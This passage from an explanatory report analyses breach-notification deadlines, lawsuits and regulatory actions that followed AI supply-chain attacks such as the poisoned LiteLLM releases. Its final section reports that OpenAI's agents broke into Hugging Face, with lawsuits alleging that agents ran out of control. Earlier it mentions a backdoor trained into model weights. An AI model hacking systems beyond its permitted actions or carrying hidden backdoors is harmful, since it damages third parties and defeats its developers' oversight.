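These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to several digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus, along with its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The proposal would give controllers 96 hours to notify the authority and require them to do so only for high-risk breaches. Addleshaw Goddard reported in September 2026 that the package was still in the legislative process, so companies should continue to plan for 72 hours.

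### NIS2, DORA and the AI Act

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, covers medium-sized and large providers of cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. A company that sells only a hosted agent may therefore be covered by NIS2 but not by the Cyber Resilience Act. It would have to report a significant incident with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. National laws differ on what triggers these deadlines and who receives the report, according to Addleshaw Goddard. NIS2 also requires companies to manage risks from their suppliers.

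A shop that sells only its own stock is probably outside NIS2. The kettle maker could be covered if it is large enough, because the directive includes manufacturers of electrical equipment.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must then submit an intermediate report and a final report.

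Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data or tampered pre-trained models. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that handles refunds for kettles would not. The original start date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Sellers can find the date that applies to them in the Act's current consolidated text.

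If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's security requirements and documenting this will satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Disclosure in the United States

Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

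Every US state has its own data breach law. These laws usually apply only to certain kinds of information, such as social security numbers, medical details or an email address together with a password. If thieves copied only names and kettle orders, the retailer might have to notify an authority in Europe but nobody in California. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. A company that stores the kinds of information covered by California's law for someone else must tell the owner of a breach immediately.

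California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, so they impose no duties on the retailer or on an ordinary seller of agents.

### A worked timeline

If the seller's agent runs on customers' servers but stores its conversations in the seller's cloud, the seller is both a manufacturer and a processor.

At 09:00 on Monday, the seller establishes that a malicious package ran in the agent and reached customer records. At 15:00 it tells its customers, including the retailer and a bank. At 10:00 on Tuesday the retailer tells the kettle maker that its list was among the records.

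| Deadline | Who | What | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | Bank | First DORA report | The bank classifies the incident as major at 18:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Seller | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing more: malicious code ran in its product |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Seller | Early warning under NIS2 | The seller's size, and whether the incident is significant under national law |
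| Thursday 09:00 | Seller | Fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act, and under NIS2 if it applies | The same facts as the early warnings |
| Thursday 15:00 | Retailer and bank | GDPR notice to the data protection authority | Whether the breach could put people at risk |
| Friday 10:00 | Kettle maker | GDPR notice to the data protection authority | Whether the breach could put people at risk |
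| Four business days after the decision | Any of them listed in the US | SEC disclosure | Whether the incident is material to that company |
| 30 days after discovery | Retailer | Notice to Californian customers | Whether the records included the kinds of data the law covers |
| One month after the fuller notification | Seller | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act | The date on which the seller filed the notification |

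Some duties have no fixed deadline. The seller must inform its users of the incident and tell the retailer about the data breach, which it did on Monday afternoon. The retailer must tell its customers about the breach without undue delay if the risk to them is high, for example because the conversations contained passwords or bank details.

On Monday morning, the seller may not know how many customers installed the poisoned version or whether the attacker copied any records. It can still send the early warning, in which it only has to state that a reportable event has occurred, whether it suspects an attack and, where known, the EU countries where the product is available.

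The retailer has a harder decision to make by Thursday afternoon, because its GDPR duty to notify depends on the risk to people. If it still cannot tell what the attacker read, Article 33 allows it to notify the authority with the facts it has and send the rest later.

A scanner alert alone at 09:00 would not have started the seller's 24-hour period. If its engineers had needed until 14:00 to confirm that the package was malicious and had run in the product, the deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act would have moved to 14:00 on Tuesday and Thursday. The engineers should replace the stolen keys without waiting for any of these deadlines.

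## What courts, regulators and customers have done

People whose data Mercor held began suing the company on 1 April 2026, the day after it confirmed that the poisoned LiteLLM releases had affected it. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. No court appears to have ruled on the claims, and Mercor appears to have settled none, so the plaintiffs' account of its security remains unproven.

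### What Mercor has confirmed

In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the experts it recruits, Mercor gave details missing from the early reports. It wrote that the LiteLLM malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder had downloaded personal information. Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring. It did not mention Lapsus$ or confirm the 4 terabytes the group had advertised.

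Mercor called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes Trivy. The description is probably a slip, because the intrusion began on the day the poisoned LiteLLM releases came out. Mercor also wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder, but by its own dates the intruder had access for about six days.

The letter came 87 days after the intruder's last known access. Mercor attributed the delay to its review of the stolen data. It had already emailed its experts about the incident in early April, so the date of the letter alone does not prove that the company missed California's 30-day deadline.

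### The lawsuits against Mercor

ComplianceHub.Wiki describes the first suits. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a later one, in which that law firm represents the plaintiffs.

| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Federal court | Defendants | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deboni | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Poor protection of contractors' data |
| Gill | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Missing basic controls, such as encryption and a second login factor |
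| Esson | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Failure to protect the tax forms that a contractor submitted with each new job |
| White and Beltran | 5 April (amended version) | Northern Texas | Mercor, LiteLLM's maker, Delve and up to ten unnamed AI companies | False security certificates and intrusive monitoring, as well as the breach |
| Ananthula | 21 April | Northern California | Mercor and others | Poor security, and profiles of workers that they could not check or correct |

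The claims against Mercor include negligence, breach of privacy and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. An implied contract is a promise inferred from how people deal with each other, so a company that asks for tax forms may be promising to keep them safe. The plaintiffs want compensation and court orders against Mercor. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

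Gill proposes a class of more than 40,000 people, while other plaintiffs claim "at least 100" members. The lower number probably reflects the 100-member minimum that many class actions must meet to qualify for federal court, rather than an estimate of the victims.

Several claims concern Mercor's normal business. White and Beltran allege that Mercor made contractors run software that took screenshots at random, and that it passed the captured material to AI companies for training. The Ananthula plaintiffs rely partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that also covers background checks on job applicants. A court could uphold these claims even if it found that Mercor had done nothing wrong in the LiteLLM attack.

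### Who owed a duty of care

To win a negligence claim, plaintiffs must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and thereby harmed them. Mercor dealt directly with its contractors. One of them, Esson, worked through its platform for a year and gave the company personal information each time she took on new work.

Causation may be harder to prove. Gill alleges that Mercor lacked a second login factor, but having one would not have stopped malware from copying keys out of a running program. Her allegations about broad access and poor monitoring fit the attack better, because narrower permissions or an alert might have limited how much the intruder downloaded.

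The contractors had no such relationship with LiteLLM's maker, and most had probably never heard of it. The maker can argue that criminals attacked it too, through Trivy. The plaintiffs can reply that LiteLLM's own executives named an unpinned scanner, and long-lived credentials that the scanner could access, among the causes.

*In re Accellion, Inc. Data Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is a partial precedent. Attackers breached Accellion, whose file transfer software many hospitals, universities and companies used, and people sued both Accellion and its clients. The judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling was not a finding that Accellion had been careless.

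LiteLLM's legal position differs because it gives its package away, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability. The disclaimer may not protect it from claims by Mercor's contractors, who never accepted the licence.

### The second LiteLLM attack, October 2026

LiteLLM's maker may find it harder to defend its conduct leading up to a later attack. In May 2026 the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to LiteLLM's own analysis, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

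In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and steal a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then published a malicious release, version 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started on the infected machine. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz compared this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

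In March the attackers exploited a poisoned tool from another supplier. In October they used a key that LiteLLM knew it had exposed, so a plaintiff would have a simpler case that the company failed to take reasonable care. The plaintiff would still have to show harm.

### What harm the plaintiffs must show

A US federal court hears a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual injury or a sufficiently serious risk of one. Inside Class Actions' *Federal Court Partially Dismisses Hacked Hard Drive Claims* (2023) describes a case that customers brought against Western Digital after attackers deleted data from their hard drives. The customers did not allege that anyone had stolen the data. The court let them sue over the lost data but not over possible future misuse.

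Mercor's contractors have a stronger case because Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data. A company that installed a poisoned LiteLLM release but replaced its keys before anyone used them would have a weaker case, because it could point to the cost of replacing the keys but the risk of later misuse would be small.

Even successful plaintiffs may receive little. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of US data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payouts were $1 to $5 per class member. At that rate, 40,000 people would receive $40,000 to $200,000 in total. Mercor might have to pay more because it held identity documents and video interviews.

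Some laws set a minimum payment, so plaintiffs do not have to prove the size of their loss. A former Uber driver relies on an Illinois law of this kind in a suit against Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that the law provides at least $250 per violation for misuse of driver's licence information. If 10,000 Illinois drivers each proved one violation, Fireworks would owe at least $2.5 million.

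The driver sued on 17 November 2026 and alleges that an intruder used stolen Fireworks credentials to reach images of Uber drivers' licences. According to the complaint, Uber's alerts did not go off because Fireworks had validated the credentials and permitted the data transfers. The case resembles the Drift theft, in which the attacker also used a supplier's valid credentials. The complaint does not involve a poisoned package. The driver sued only Fireworks, the supplier, unlike Deboni, Gill and Esson, who sued only Mercor, the company they had dealt with.

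### What a security certificate is worth

White and Beltran sued Delve because LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

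The case against Delve began in March 2026, when DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the company in *Delve* of inventing evidence of board meetings and tests, and of using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical. White and Beltran also cite 494 reports, so their complaint probably repeats the group's findings rather than independently confirming them.

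Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final reports and that the evidence it is accused of fabricating consisted of standard templates.

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* does not name the vendor, but the description fits Delve. The AICPA can act against its members and refer unlicensed auditors to state authorities. It has also issued guidance on SOC 2 for accountants who review other firms' audits, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

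Even if the allegations are true, White and Beltran would need evidence connecting the certificates to the theft. They would have to show that Mercor, which was not a Delve customer, had relied on LiteLLM's certificates, and that a genuine audit would have led LiteLLM to fix the weaknesses that the attackers used. A good auditor might have objected to long-lived publishing credentials, but could easily have missed one unpinned scanner.

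After the breach, LiteLLM left Delve and said it would seek new certification through a competitor, Vanta. The plaintiffs treat this as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate. The switch is weak evidence of that, because a company might drop a supplier accused of fraud without knowing whether the accusation was true.

IANS Research warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may bear the legal risk. The retailer should therefore ask a supplier for the full audit report and check who wrote it, which controls the auditor tested and over what period.

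### How Mercor's customers responded

After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The AI companies were worried about contractors' personal data and also about their own training methods, because Mercor's files could reveal how its customers select and label training data, which a competitor could copy.

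The breach does not seem to have deterred investors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July Mercor was in early talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Mercor told investors that it already had at least one preliminary offer at that price. The article lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, but not Meta.

### Fines, investigations and criminal charges

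It is unclear whether any authority has fined a company over a compromised package, model or connected AI tool. Data protection authorities can take years to decide a case, and they do not always announce investigations. The Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches are recent, so any decisions about them could still be years away.

The Drift attackers took data from Salesforce's customers, and Salesforce faces private lawsuits. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge combined 13 class actions alleging negligent security into one case, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Criminals stole data from Salesforce customers in several ways in 2025, so these suits may not all concern Drift. For the Drift theft, Salesforce can point out that Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

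Police have taken the clearest official action over poisoned packages, charging two Australians they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. One man faces eight charges and the other six. Police allege that the group paid both men in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The charges against the 21-year-old include refusing to hand over device passwords.

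The prosecution may not settle who carried out each attack. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, described TeamPCP as a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a single group (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*).

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A model provider can change what its model does without any outside attacker. The US government cited this risk to justify excluding Anthropic from its supply chain.

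The dispute began when the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In letters dated 3 March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It had never done this to an American company before, as Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes. Anthropic sued in two courts six days later.

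Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the department had used two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it went to court in California to challenge a designation under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, and to a federal appeals court in Washington to challenge one under section 4713 of the law on public contracts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. She called the Pentagon's conduct "Orwellian" and cited Pentagon records that gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In August the court ruled that this designation violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

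By contrast, the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that the model was unpredictable and opaque. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

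The government also argued that the California ruling was irrelevant because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

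The two results may be compatible, because a department can have a real security concern and still unlawfully punish a company for its public statements. The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt showed that the concern is sound.

Every provider of a hosted model has control similar to Anthropic's, and other companies' models are just as opaque, so neither control nor opacity explains why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government's distrust does explain it, but that distrust arose from a disagreement over permitted uses. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. The majority reasoned about what Anthropic could do and did not find that it had tampered with a model.

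### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs' recommendations, which are not law, are to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to support American open models. The chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years.

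Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at their tasks. These models also give companies more control than hosted models do. Once a company has stored a model on its own servers, the developer cannot change or withdraw the weights, so the Pentagon's worry about a supplier's continuing influence does not apply.

The chairs' concern is more plausible for behaviour that a developer trained into the weights before release, like the backdoor in the SilentCall experiment. But a developer in any country could plant such a backdoor, and no known theft of company data has involved one. A ban limited to sensitive systems is therefore easier to justify than a general ban.

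### California's suit against OpenAI

Two suits concern the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In one, filed in a California state court in late September, a legal nonprofit argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and asks the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

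California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A state has more power to enforce its laws than a nonprofit does, but California's claims are also unproven.

In these suits, the courts must decide how far a developer is responsible for what its own agents do. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack themselves, and nobody has alleged that a criminal tampered with them. In the Mercor cases, by contrast, a criminal tampered with a component, and the dispute is over whether the supplier or its customer should have prevented the theft.

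The intrusion could have become a supply-chain compromise if the agents had altered a popular model, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they did.
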